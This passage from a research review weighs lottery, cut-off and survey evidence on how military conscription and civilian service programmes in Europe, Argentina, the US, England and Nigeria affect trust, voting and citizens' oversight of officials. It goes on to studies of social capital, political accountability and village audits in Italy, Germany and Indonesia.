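The study's estimate for generalised trust was very close to zero, so the true effect of being called up probably lies between about −0.12 and 0.12 SD. Dividing by 0.479 again gives a range of about −0.25 to 0.25 SD for the effect of serving. The study therefore rules out a very large change in trust, but not one as large as the fall in American trust between 1972 and 2018 (roughly 0.24 SD). An effect of 0.08 SD, the average for contact alone in Lowe's pooled experiments, would be far too small for it to detect.

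The estimated effect on institutional trust was negative. If the call-up had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, which in a sample of this size implies an estimate of about −0.09 SD. Jakobsen and Serritzlew conclude that their study was too small to detect an effect the size of the European one, which they quote as 0.026 SD. But 0.026 is the difference on an index from 0 to 1. In standard deviations, the European effect is probably a little over 0.1, close to the Danish estimate. The two indexes differ, since the Danish one covers parliament, the police and the military. Even so, the Danish result weakly supports the idea that conscription lowers institutional trust, and it is not good evidence that conscription is harmless.

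### Serving far from home in Spain

The Danish lottery compares men who served with men who did not, so any effect of contact is mixed with the effects of drill, discipline and lost time. A Spanish lottery comes closer to separating them. Until 1991, a public draw in each province decided where conscripts would serve. About a third stayed in their home region and the rest went elsewhere, so both groups did military service but only those sent away lived among people from another part of the country.

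Bagues and Roth (2023), in *Interregional Contact and the Formation of a Shared Identity*, surveyed 3,231 men, aged 59 on average, who had taken part in these draws. For men sent away from their home region, about 5% of fellow conscripts came from that region, compared with about 35% for men who stayed. Roughly half of the men sent away would otherwise never have lived outside their home region.

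Decades later, the men felt warmer towards people from the region where they had served, by 0.067 standard deviations, or about 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. They may also have thought those people slightly more honest. When Bagues and Roth asked how many lost wallets people in various Spanish cities would return, the men gave slightly higher numbers for the region where they had served, but this effect was only marginally significant.

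The goodwill spread from a few comrades and neighbours to a whole region, but there was no clear sign that it went further. Men sent away did not feel significantly warmer towards the rest of Spain. When Bagues and Roth asked them to divide €100 between a random Spaniard and a random person from their own province, they were not significantly more generous to the Spaniard.

Bagues and Roth looked separately at men from the Basque Country, Navarre, Catalonia, Galicia and the Balearic Islands, where regional nationalism is strong. Serving in another region raised these men's identification with Spain by 0.22 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gap between them and other Spaniards. Men from the rest of Spain showed no change.

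The researchers had not planned this split, which would normally be a reason for doubt. However, *Intergroup Contact and Nation Building* (Cáceres-Delpiano, De Moragas and colleagues, 2020) found much the same pattern in separate surveys of 679 men. Among those from Catalonia, the Basque Country, Navarre and Galicia, being assigned to serve in another region raised the share who felt at least as Spanish as they did Catalan, Basque, Navarrese or Galician by 11 percentage points, from about 61%. Women born on the same dates, who had not served, showed no such effect.

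Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues also found that men from these four regions who had been assigned elsewhere were about 11 points more likely to have voted in the last general election, and 11 points less likely to have voted for a regionalist party. Only about 170 of their respondents came from the four regions, so 11 points is about nine people in a group of 85. Bagues and Roth, with a much larger sample, found little effect on votes for regionalist parties, but they did find higher turnout among men whose backgrounds predicted a weak attachment to Spain. The turnout result is therefore the more believable of the two.

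A stronger national identity has no obvious effect on oversight. A Catalan who feels more Spanish may take more interest in what ministers in Madrid are doing, or may be more willing to forgive them.

In some years the draw also exempted a few men from service, and Bagues and Roth surveyed 387 of them. Conscripts from the nationalist regions who served at home felt no more Spanish than these men, while those who served elsewhere seemed to feel somewhat more Spanish. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that being away from home mattered more than military service itself.

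### Sharing a room in Norway

In Norway, Henning Finseraas and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned army recruits from the ethnic majority to rooms with or without a recruit from a minority. The recruits then played a trust game for real money, like the one in Lowe's cricket experiment. Those who had shared a room with a minority recruit showed more trust in partners from minorities. This is some of the best evidence that living together in the army can build trust as well as friendship, but it concerns trust in particular groups, and the recruits played the game soon after moving in together.

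Another Norwegian experiment shows why the timing matters. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) studied men whom the army had randomly assigned to live and train in squads with or without women. After eight weeks, men from mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones, and 8 points more likely to think that couples should share housework equally. Six months later, when the men no longer lived in those squads, their attitudes no longer differed from those of other men.

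Spanish service lasted between 9 and 24 months, which may be one reason its effects persisted for decades. The men in Spain also lived in an unfamiliar place, whereas the Norwegians in both groups had the same training in the same camps and differed only in whom they lived with.

### What the army taught in Argentina

Argentina chose its conscripts by lottery for most of the twentieth century, using the last three digits of each man's identity number. In *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023) surveyed 3,086 men born between 1944 and 1975. Serving raised an index of national pride and attachment by 0.23 standard deviations. Former conscripts also thought that more of their fellow Argentinians were like them "in what is most important", and were less likely to object to neighbours from other groups. Their friends were more varied too, and those from poor families,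 for example, were more likely to have a friend of high social status.

This is broader social integration than any of the European studies found, but service had no significant effect on what Ronconi and Ramos-Toro call civic values, an index that combined how often men voted with their views on tax evasion and on punishing criminals without involving the state. Compulsory voting in Argentina leaves service little room to raise turnout, but it does not explain the lack of change in the men's views.

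The increase in national pride was stronger among men who had mixed with soldiers from different backgrounds, but it was still clear among those who had not, so contact does not seem to have been the main cause. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro give more weight to what the army taught. Conscripts saluted the flag every day and swore loyalty to it, and decades later they still talked more often than other men about the values they had learned.

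If teaching matters this much, the result depends on who does it. Half of the age groups in the survey served under military governments. Men who served before the return to democracy in 1983 had relatively worse civic values than those who served after it. Conscripts also tended to adopt the economic views of the government they served under. Those who served under a protectionist government favoured regulation more, and those who served under a pro-market one disliked it more. A government could therefore use a service programme to make young people easier to govern, which is a danger if the programme is meant to help citizens check on the state.

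Jakobsen and Serritzlew summarise other research on the Argentine lottery that found less favourable effects. Ertola Navajas and colleagues found that conscription produced a more military mindset, Gibbons and Rossi found more sexist attitudes, and Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky found more crime. In Denmark, by contrast, Albæk and colleagues found that being conscripted reduced crime.

### Voting, party hostility and immigrants

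Some other European evidence is more favourable to conscription. Fize and Louis-Sidois (2020) found that military service in France raised voter turnout. Weiss (2022) compared age groups across Europe and found that those exposed to conscription felt less hostility towards supporters of rival parties. This result need not conflict with Bove and colleagues' finding of lower trust in institutions, since a man can distrust parliament and still get on well with people who vote differently. Both attitudes might even help citizens who want to hold a ministry to account.

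Conscription, however, seems to worsen men's attitudes to foreigners. In *Serving Countries, Shaping Views*, De Luca, Montalbano and Stillman (2025) compared men who had to serve with men who narrowly avoided service in 21 European countries. The men who had to serve were more negative about immigrants, while women of the same ages showed no such difference. The effect was larger in countries with high immigration.

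Studies disagree about whether conscription goes with higher public confidence in the armed forces. Choulis, Bakaki and Böhmelt (2021) found that people in European countries with conscription tend to support their militaries more. *The Soldier in the State*, which draws on international data from 2006 to 2021, links selective conscription to lower confidence. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence either way, because a country under threat may be more likely both to keep the draft and to have a public that admires its soldiers.

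### Why the findings differ

Researchers describe all this as evidence on conscription, but they have compared different groups of people.

| Study | Groups compared | What the difference captures |
|---|---|---|
| Bove and colleagues | Men born just before and just after the cut-off for service | Service, and anything else about belonging to the last age groups liable for it |
| Jakobsen and Serritzlew | Men with low and high lottery numbers | Service, and the reaction to being called up |
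| Bagues and Roth | Conscripts sent away and conscripts who stayed in their region | Living elsewhere and meeting people from other regions |
| Finseraas and colleagues | Recruits with and without a minority roommate | Contact with a minority roommate |
| Ronconi and Ramos-Toro | Men who served because of the lottery and similar men who did not | The whole experience of service |

A lottery is the cleaner design, but all the men in it grew up knowing that the state might conscript them for a year. If that knowledge lowered everyone's trust in politicians, a lottery study would miss the effect, while a comparison of men born before and after the cut-off might detect it. Men who resent losing a lottery also might not resent a duty that fell on everyone.

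The results also depend on which divisions exist in the country and who is in the barracks. A Danish recruit from Copenhagen may share a dormitory with a farmer's son from Jutland, but the two probably never thought of themselves as belonging to rival nations. Many Basque and Catalan conscripts saw a divide between themselves and other Spaniards, and the change occurred among men from those regions. Immigrants without citizenship generally don't serve at all. An army that teaches recruits what they have in common as Frenchmen or Germans might make them feel more different from people outside the barracks, which would fit De Luca and colleagues' result. In Norway, where some recruits had a roommate from a minority, trust in minorities rose.

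Chance probably does not explain the difference between Argentina and Denmark on national feeling. If serving had raised Danish men's attachment to their country by 0.23 SD, as it did in Argentina, the men called up would have scored about 0.11 SD higher than the rest. They scored slightly lower, and an effect of 0.11 SD is at or beyond the edge of the range consistent with the Danish data. The political setting may explain some of the difference, since conscripts in Denmark served under a long-established democracy and many of those in Argentina served under generals who wanted to instil patriotism. Jakobsen and Serritzlew think differences between the two conscription systems also explain why authoritarian attitudes rose in one country and, if anything, fell in the other.

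The choice of outcome matters most for collective oversight. National pride, warmth towards another region and interest in politics are easy to confuse, but service can change one without changing the others. Of these studies, only the Danish one reports a standard survey measure of generalised trust, and it found no effect. The Norwegian trust game comes closest to contradicting that result, but it measured how soldiers treated partners from minorities, which is a much narrower kind of trust. The main civic behaviour these researchers examined was voter turnout, and they did not ask whether former conscripts were more likely to attend a council meeting, request public records or join a campaign against a government decision.

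Nearly all of this evidence also concerns men who served when military service meant something different. The Danes in the study drew their numbers in 2000, when they seemed unlikely to be drawn into a war in Europe. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several European governments have brought back or expanded conscription, or considered doing so. A recruit who believes his country may need him could come away with a different view of the state, but researchers won't be able to measure that for years.

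## What does civilian national service do to trust and participation?

Civilian service places young people in schools, clinics and parks, without the drill and military culture that may explain some of conscription's effects. But most civilian schemes are voluntary. Without a draft lottery, researchers need another way to separate the effect of serving from the character of the people who sign up, and many evaluations don't have one.

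### An admissions cut-off at Teach For America

Teach For America is a non-profit that sends American graduates to teach for two years in poor communities. Since 2007 it has scored applicants on how well it expects them to teach, using their academic records, personal statements and interviews, and it recommends admitting those above a set cut-off. Mo, Holbein and Elder (2022), in *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, used that cut-off to measure how the two years of teaching affect voting.

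The researchers started with the 120,329 people who reached the final interviews between 2007 and 2015. Just over a quarter answered a later survey that asked where they lived, and the researchers searched for 28,662 of them in a file of about 200 million registered voters. The file shows who voted but not whom they voted for, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's own reports of whether they voted. They measured whether each person voted in 2012 or 2014, at least two years after applying.

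In a simple regression discontinuity, everyone above the cut-off joins the programme and no one below it does. This one is "fuzzy" because Teach For America also considered other factors and admitted applicants could decline. The analysis has four steps.

1. Check that nobody could aim for the right side of the line. Applicants and interviewers did not know the cut-off or how Teach For America weighted the parts of the score, and applicants just above and just below it had similar backgrounds.
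2. Look for a gap before service. In elections before they applied, the two groups' turnout differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.
3. Measure the gap after service. Applicants just above the cut-off were 5.7 or 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote, depending on how the researchers matched applicants to voter records.
4. Divide that gap by the extra share of people who served because they scored above the cut-off.

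The last step is the same calculation that researchers use for a draft lottery:

effect of serving = (Y⁺ − Y⁻) ÷ (D⁺ − D⁻)

Y⁺ and Y⁻ are turnout just above and just below the cut-off, and D⁺ and D⁻ are the shares who served. The published estimates imply that crossing the cut-off raised the share who served by about 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Dividing the turnout gap by 0.2 multiplies it by five, and the researchers estimate that serving raised turnout by 30.1 or 42.3 points.

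The two pairs of figures are easy to confuse. The 5.7 to 8.6 points are the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of scoring just above the line. The paper's abstract presents them as the difference between participants and similar non-participants, but only about one in five of these applicants served because of their score.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 5.7-point gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 30.1-point estimate is compatible with a true effect from about 3 to 57 points. A 42-point effect would raise turnout from 50% to 92%, which is hard to believe of any programme. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any error by five. If a letter of acceptance made people 1 point more likely to vote, whether or not they went on to teach, it would add 5 points to the estimated effect of serving.

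Even the smaller figures are large compared with the effects of election campaigning. Doorstep canvassing raises turnout by about 2.5 points on average, on the same intention-to-treat measure. But Teach For America takes two years, compared with a few minutes for a canvasser's visit. A government that only wanted more young people to vote would have simpler options, such as classroom lessons on registering and voting, which raised young people's turnout by 5.7 points in one American programme.

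In an earlier study of the same organisation, McAdam and Brandt (2009) found the opposite. People who had completed the programme voted less and did less community service than a seemingly similar group. The study by Mo and colleagues deserves more weight because it used official voting records and a cut-off that applicants couldn't see.

### What the teachers learned about disadvantage

The addresses came from a survey that Mo and Katharine Conn had used to study how the programme changed applicants' attitudes. In Mo and colleagues' summary, participants became more aware of the difficulties of disadvantaged communities and more dissatisfied with the political system. They also became more optimistic that reform was possible and that they could help bring it about.

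This combination may be more useful for oversight than trust in government. A teacher who has spent two winters in a school with broken heating may conclude both that the education department is failing and that complaining to it is worthwhile. Someone who believed only that the department was failing would probably do nothing about it. But these are attitudes, and the voting records show only that people voted, not whether anyone questioned an official between elections.

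Mo and colleagues could not establish whether the change in attitudes caused the change in voting. American law forbids national service programmes to mobilise voters, so Teach For America is unlikely to have caused the change by urging participants to vote. But participants also met teachers and local organisations that were free to encourage them. Teachers may also vote more than other people, though Mo and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect.

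### Would a whole generation respond the same way?

The people in this study had finished or nearly finished university, wanted to teach in poor communities and had reached the last round of a competitive selection. The effect seemed larger among men and among applicants from better-off families, although the differences between groups were uncertain. A compulsory scheme would include people who left school early, dislike classrooms or resent the idea of service.

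Most proposals for national service are for a single year, but the best evidence for civilian service comes from a two-year programme. Mo and colleagues found no consistent sign of higher turnout among people who completed only part of that programme, including those who taught for one year. This does not prove that one year is too short, because the samples were small and people who quit early may differ from those who stay.

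### AmeriCorps after one year and after eight

AmeriCorps, the main American service programme, takes a wider range of people, usually for about a year. *Serving Country and Community* (Jastrzab, Giordono and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 2,000 members who joined in 1999–2000 and almost 2,000 people who had shown interest in joining but did not enrol.

The study covered two branches. Members of the larger branch, State and National, work for local organisations such as tutoring charities and mostly live at home. The study compared them with people who had phoned an information line. Members of the much smaller National Civilian Community Corps (NCCC) are aged 18 to 24, live together for ten months and travel in teams from project to project. The study compared them with eligible applicants who either did not get a place or declined one.

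The researchers compared how each group's answers changed over time, giving more weight to non-members who resembled members in background and previous volunteering. This removes more bias than comparing alumni with the public, but it cannot adjust for unrecorded traits. For example, people who only phone for a leaflet may be less determined than people who enrol.

The Corporation for National and Community Service, which ran AmeriCorps, reported on the same people eight years after they enrolled (*Still Serving*, 2008). The table gives the effects for State and National members in standard deviations.

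| Outcome | About one year after enrolling | Eight years after |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of connection to the community | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Understanding of local problems | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Confidence in working with local government | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in starting a local campaign or project | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Importance of taking part in the neighbourhood | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Importance of civic duties such as voting | 0.16 | 0.06 |
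| Appreciation of cultural and ethnic diversity | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The effects of 0.06 or less are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Former members' greater sense of civic duty faded, but they still felt more able than the comparison group to get a pothole fixed or an issue on a state ballot. If that confidence is justified, it is a gain in civic capacity. But the survey recorded only what people thought they could do, and nobody checked whether they had got anything fixed. Only 58% of the people who answered the first survey were still taking part in this one.

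Jastrzab and colleagues also measured activism, combining three questions on attending community meetings and events, joining organisations, and writing to newspapers or organisations about an issue. Relative to the comparison group, activism rose by 0.16 standard deviations (SD) in State and National and by 0.44 SD in NCCC. Of the three activities, only writing clearly increased in State and National.

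The NCCC figure is less impressive than it looks. The gap opened because the comparison group became less active, and members were no more active than before they joined. They also answered during their last two weeks of service, when attending community events could have been part of the job.

Service had no detectable effect on voting. In State and National, 77% of members and 76% of the comparison group said they had voted in the 2000 presidential election. NCCC members were 11 percentage points more likely to vote than their comparison group, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni of national service program continue to get involved in volunteering* reports that State and National alumni were slightly less likely than the comparison group to have voted in 2006.

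The Teach For America study covered different people and longer service, and it used official records, so these results do not flatly contradict it. People who ask about AmeriCorps also vote at high rates already, which leaves less room for service to raise their turnout. But AmeriCorps members are closer to the mix of people a national programme would recruit, and there is no good evidence of higher turnout among them.

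### When living together made attitudes worse

Of the programmes in this research, NCCC is closest to the usual picture of national service, because young adults from across the country live together and do physical work together. Its members came to value relationships across cultural and ethnic lines less, by 0.39 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. On a yes-or-no question, a change that size would cut the share answering yes from 50% to about 30%. No other negative effect in the 2004 study was statistically significant.

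Jastrzab and colleagues suspect that ten months at close quarters had led to quarrels, and that members questioned in the final fortnight had not yet had time to reflect. Peter Frumkin, who studied the programme, told Youth Today that the effect faded in the long term. If so, this negative effect was temporary, like the improvement in men's attitudes in Norway's mixed army squads, which disappeared after the squads split up.

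Ethnic mixing may not have caused the decline. According to the Corporation for National and Community Service, 86% of the NCCC members in the study were white, so a typical team of 10 to 12 had one or two members from other groups. In State and National, only 46% were white, and attitudes did not change. Living together may have been the problem, with members blaming "diversity" for disputes about noise and washing-up. Planners should probably worry less about a team's ethnic mix than about whether members get time away from each other.

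### England's National Citizen Service

National Citizen Service was an English programme for 16- and 17-year-olds that aimed to mix teenagers from different backgrounds. It was much shorter than national service usually is. The original summer version lasted three to four weeks, in which teams of 12 to 15 did outdoor activities, stayed away from home and spent 60 hours on a local project such as building a communal garden. The government announced the end of the scheme in November 2024 and wound it down from March 2025.

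The most encouraging result comes from Laurence (2019), *Youth Engagement, Positive Interethnic Contact, and 'Associational Bridges'*, which compared 1,371 participants in the summer 2015 programme with 1,946 similar teenagers who had shown an interest but did not take part that summer. Both groups answered a survey before the programme and again four to six months after it ended. They reported whether none, hardly any, some or many of the people they would happily contact for advice or a favour were of another race or ethnicity.

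Participants' answers on this four-point scale rose by 0.2 points more than the comparison group's, which is equivalent to one participant in five moving up one point. The gain was about 0.5 points in the most segregated areas and 0.1 in the least segregated. Before the programme, teenagers from segregated areas had fewer friends from other groups, but afterwards they had nearly caught up.

Laurence attributes this to how the scheme recruited. Each local area tried to recruit participants who matched the ethnic mix of its teenagers, so a boy from an almost entirely white estate might share a raft with someone from a mostly Asian neighbourhood two miles away. Participants who rated the experience below 8 out of 10 gained nothing. That fits the idea that only good contact produces friendships, although the others could equally have enjoyed it because they made friends.

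Only about half of the people invited to the second survey completed it, and those who did not had been less trusting at the start. The results may therefore not hold for the teenagers such a programme most needs to reach. They also concern friends, not strangers. Laurence warns that, according to some research, friendly contact with a majority makes members of disadvantaged minorities less willing to campaign against inequality. A programme could then improve relations between groups while weakening one source of pressure on those in power.

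The final evaluation was larger but less favourable. *Evaluation of National Citizen Service 2023 to 2025* (2026), by the British government's culture department (DCMS), covers a redesigned programme with local activities, online activities and shorter residential trips. Nearly half of the 601,068 "experiences" the programme delivered came from a single online game about money. The main analysis covers only the trips, which lasted two to four nights.

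Evaluators surveyed 2,984 teenagers before a trip and again four to nine months later. They compared this group with 2,949 others from the national pupil database, matched on age, gender, ethnicity, deprivation and other characteristics. If the two groups' answers changed differently, the evaluators attributed the difference to the programme.

The importance participants placed on mixing with and respecting different people rose by 0.13 SD relative to the comparison group, mostly because the comparison group's score fell. Participants' own score barely changed. They also took up a wider range of volunteering, but not for more hours.

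Participants' scores on a separate measure of social inclusion fell by 0.16 relative to the comparison group. This measure asked whether they treated everyone with respect, stood up for people who were being picked on and found it hard to work with people from different backgrounds. The evaluators found no effect on civic engagement or on a combined score for questions about the local area, which included whether people there could be trusted and whether the respondent could influence local decisions. These questions were the closest the evaluation came to measuring generalised trust, but the combined score could hide a change in one of them.

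DCMS suggests that teenagers' self-ratings fell where the trips made them more aware of their own shortcomings. A girl who had rarely worked with people unlike herself might have said at first that she found it easy, then rated herself lower after finding it hard on the trip. This is plausible, but it calls for equal caution about the rises, since they also rely on teenagers rating themselves. Many also answered the second survey during exam season.

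The 2015 and 2023 results are not comparable enough to show that the scheme had stopped working. DCMS notes that an evaluation of the longer 2019 programme found improvements of more than 0.10 in life skills, and the organisations running the new trips expected less from a few nights away. The measures also changed, from friendships in Laurence's study to principles and self-image in the later survey. The comparison groups differed too, because the teenagers in Laurence's had at least considered taking part. A fair test of length would offer both versions in the same year and ask the same questions about each.

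### Nigeria's compulsory year

Nigeria created its National Youth Service Corps after the civil war of 1967–70 to help hold the country together. The corps's head, Olakunle Nafiu, said in April 2026 that it remained central to national unity, according to Peoples Gazette's *NYSC has strengthened national unity since civil war* (2026). The corps posts graduates to different states at random, so researchers can check part of that claim.

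*Does Exposure to Other Ethnic Regions Promote National Integration?* (Okunogbe, 2024) surveyed former participants seven years after their service. It compared people who had served in states where their own ethnic group was the majority with people who had served in states where another group was. As in the Spanish conscription studies, both groups had served, so the comparison isolates the effect of living in another region. The main analysis covers 582 graduates who are Yoruba, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. It leaves out people who had influenced their own posting, as the appendix explains.

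Those who served in another group's region were five times more likely to be living elsewhere in the country. They also had more romantic relationships across ethnic lines and expressed greater national pride. These are unusually large and lasting changes in how people live, and it is harder to exaggerate a move or a relationship than an opinion in a survey.

But Okunogbe found that the same people also took more pride in their own ethnic group. Living as a minority may make people more aware of where they come from, as it often does for emigrants. A government that hoped service would replace ethnic loyalty with national loyalty would be disappointed. But the two evidently grew together, and this didn't stop people from settling and forming relationships elsewhere.

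The Nigerian study is the best evidence that compulsory civilian service can have lasting effects, but it applies to graduates in a country with strong regional divisions. It also cannot show the effect of service compared with no service. A scheme that posted young people to the next town would probably achieve much less, since these graduates changed because they spent a year in another region.

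### Why alumni surveys prove so little

Campaigners usually cite simpler figures. Bennett reports that nearly four in five American service alumni say they are likely to have fruitful conversations with people they disagree with, compared with 52% before they served. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gives the exact figure as 77%. These figures, and the finding that 91% of alumni vote regularly, come from a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 alumni by Bennett's group, Service Year Alliance.

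Self-selection affects the voting figure in two ways. The AmeriCorps evaluation shows how much it can matter that keen voters are more likely to serve. About half of American adults voted in 2000, compared with 77% of State and National members. But members' turnout was only 1 percentage point higher than that of people who had asked about joining but had not joined.

Alumni then chose whether to answer. Service Year Alliance's *2025 Service Year Alums Survey* (2025) was open to anyone who had served in AmeriCorps or the Peace Corps and offered a chance to win a $100 gift card. Service Year Alliance's *2026 Service Year Alums Survey* (2026) recruited similarly. Suppose that 70% of 10,000 alumni vote regularly, and that 4% of these voters but only 1% of the others reply. The survey would get replies from 280 voters and 30 non-voters, and would show about 90% of alumni voting regularly. A larger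 number of replies would not correct this if voters were still four times as likely to respond.

The 52% figure on conversations almost certainly relies on people's memories of what they were like before they served, perhaps a decade earlier, because the organisers called the 2025 survey the first national survey of service alumni. People who believe that service changed them may remember being more closed-minded than they were. Even if their memories are accurate, many people get better at handling disagreement between 20 and 30 without any programme. Saying that one is "likely" to have a fruitful conversation is also a prediction about oneself, and the other person might not find the conversation as fruitful.

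Respondents could also guess which answers would please the organisers. Service Year Alliance's *2025 Year in Review* describes the survey's purpose as "evidencing the transformational experience of service". The survey can still show what alumni value about their service and which skills they think they gained. So can a study, summarised by City Year (2024), of more than 2,000 former members of an education programme. But neither can show that service caused any difference.

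France's Service national universel, which began in 2019 with stays of about two weeks for volunteers aged 15 to 17, raises the same difficulty. The participants chose to go, and their satisfaction with the stay is poor evidence that it changed how much they trust strangers.

Better evaluations are possible, and some already exist for other outcomes. AmeriCorps (2024) reviewed eleven studies of alumni and long-serving participants, four of which tried to measure the impact of service. The University of Maryland (2026) surveyed members of Maryland's state-run service year when they enrolled and about six months after they finished, and compared their jobs, wages and education with those of similar people in a national census survey. With little extra work, a survey like this could also ask the standard question about whether most people can be trusted, though the comparison group would have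 to answer it too.

A lottery would be the cleanest test of what service does to trust and participation. When NCCC had more qualified applicants than places, it could have chosen among them at random and later compared those who got in with those who did not. Any oversubscribed programme could do the same, and the applicants it turned away would be no worse off than they are now.

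## Do trusting, active citizens hold the powerful to account?

The most favourable studies of national service found higher voter turnout, more varied friendships or greater confidence in dealing with local government, but none checked whether former participants ever got an official to reverse a decision. Other researchers have come closer to that question. Some compared places with stronger and weaker civic life, and others ran experiments in which villagers and patients tried to monitor the people providing their roads and clinics.

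### Italian voters and their politicians

In 1970 Italy set up regional governments with similar powers across most of the country. The American political scientist Robert Putnam followed them for two decades and reported in *Making Democracy Work* (1993) that the northern ones generally performed better, for example in passing budgets on time and answering citizens' enquiries. The northern regions also had more choirs, football clubs and newspaper readers. Putnam argued that people who cooperate in clubs learn to trust one another and to expect more of their officials. He called the networks, habits and trust that make cooperation easier "social capital".

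It is hard to be sure that civic life made the difference, because there were only 20 regions to compare and the north was also much richer. It is also unclear how civic groups such as choirs would improve a government's budgeting. In *Social Capital and Political Accountability*, Nannicini, Stella and colleagues (2012) tested one possible explanation, that voters in places with more social capital are more willing to punish politicians who misbehave.

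Their model has two kinds of voter. Civic voters judge a politician by what she does for the whole country, and uncivic voters by what she does for their own region. If everyone is uncivic, she can take public money for herself and play the regions off against one another. Each region lowers its demands, because she could drop a demanding one and buy support elsewhere. To win, she has to satisfy the uncivic voters in M regions:

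M = N ÷ [2(1 − σ)]

If no voters are civic, a politician needs to satisfy half the regions to win. She needs two-thirds of them if a quarter of voters are civic, and five-sixths if 40% are. Satisfying more regions leaves her less to take for herself, so even a minority of civic voters protects everyone else. Once civic voters make up half the electorate, they decide the election themselves.

Nannicini and colleagues measured social capital mainly by blood donations per head, because Italians get no payment or legal benefit for giving blood. A donor helps a stranger she will never meet, which makes her similar to the civic voter in their model, but giving blood is not the same as believing that most strangers can be trusted.

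The first test covers members of the lower house from 1948 to the late 1980s. Voters chose a party and could also cast personal votes for individual candidates. Prosecutors needed parliament's permission to pursue a member, and their requests usually made the news. In districts with above-median blood donation, politicians named in a request lost about 9% of their personal votes, or 21% if the alleged crime was serious, such as corruption or fraud. In the other districts, they lost none. The difference between the two groups of districts is statistically significant only for serious crimes.

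The second test covers 1994 to 2001 and measures absence as the share of parliamentary votes that a member missed without a legitimate reason, which averaged 38%. In provinces with above-median blood donation, a one-standard-deviation increase in absence cut a member's chance of re-election in the same district by 11.8 percentage points. In the other provinces, it slightly raised that chance. But a quarter of the seats went to candidates on closed party lists, where voters could not pick individuals. Among these members, the researchers found no reliable link between social capital and either attendance or punishment. Apparently, civic-minded voters could hold members to account only when the ballot let them choose between individual candidates.

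These results are only suggestive. Civic-mindedness was not randomly assigned to provinces, and the blood donation figures date from 1995, after every election in the first test. The result of the second test also depends on the method. When the researchers treated social capital as a continuous scale instead of splitting provinces at the median, they estimated that absentees did better in provinces with average social capital and did worse only in the most civic ones. Newspapers may explain part of the pattern. Politicians from districts with more blood donors faced fewer prosecution requests, but this link weakened and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for newspaper circulation. It did hold up with a different measure of social capital.

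### How clubs helped the Nazi party

Clubs can also help a movement that destroys the institutions citizens would use for oversight. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted the associations in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s, including singing societies, gymnastics clubs and pigeon breeders' groups. They compared the counts with a sample of Nazi Party membership records. Between January 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 inhabitants joined the party in places with more clubs per head than the median, compared with 28 in the rest. After adjustment for religion, city size and the share of industrial workers, places with one standard deviation more clubs had at least 15% faster entry into the party.

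The history makes it less likely that towns that leaned towards the Nazis simply liked clubs more. Many German clubs grew out of the liberal movement behind the 1848 revolution, and towns that sent delegates to that year's left-wing Democratic Congresses still had more clubs in the 1920s. Clubs recorded in the 1860s, long before the Nazi party existed, also predict how fast people joined it.

Historical records suggest that Nazi party members recruited the people they sang and exercised with, and that meeting Nazis socially made others trust the party's intentions. In towns with many clubs, each member attracted more newcomers. Clubs that mixed different sorts of people were as strongly associated with party growth as clubs for people who were alike, so mixing offered no protection. A national service scheme would create the same kind of networks, and an extremist movement could recruit through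 them as easily as a campaign for public records could.

In German states with more stable governments, however, Satyanath and colleagues found no link between clubs and Nazi growth. Stable states may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the effect of civic life depends on the institutions around it. The study also contradicts an older theory that dictators succeed among socially isolated people. Riley's earlier work on the rise of fascism in Italy, whose clubs Putnam admired, also challenged that theory.

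### Watching a road in Java

Experiments avoid many of these historical puzzles, because researchers can change how closely people watch officials and see what happens. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget. An elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers.

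Olken tested government audits against wider participation. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before building started that the state audit agency would definitely inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Separately, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where the team had to account for the money. Others received both the invitations and anonymous comment forms. Villagers returned the forms in sealed boxes, and the organisers summarised them at the meetings.

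To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material had been used. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Olken built test roads to learn how much material is normally lost in honest construction, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with the cost the village had reported.

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. An audit cost about $335 per village and cut theft by about $468. Some cheating shifted to hiring, as project officials in audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

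The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers who received them were more likely to discuss corruption openly. But neither the invitations nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did substantially reduce the theft of wages, but not the theft of materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who demands his unpaid wages keeps them, while a villager who complains about thin gravel shares the benefit with 2,500 neighbours but is the only one who makes enemies. Missing materials may also have been harder to detect, since a labourer knows what he was paid, but Olken needed engineers to find out how much gravel was in the road.

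The other exception was when schools handed out the comment forms. Missing spending then fell by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points, about as much as with an audit, though the result is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. When neighbourhood heads tied to the village government did so, missing spending did not change. The heads had probably given the forms to their friends, because the comments that came back were more favourable even though more money was missing in those villages.

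The audits also involved citizens. Auditors found at least one violation in 90% of the villages they visited, but most violations were procedural, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. They read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so dishonest officials had to face their neighbours. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the auditors and how much from the villagers at the meeting.

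### Watching a clinic in Uganda

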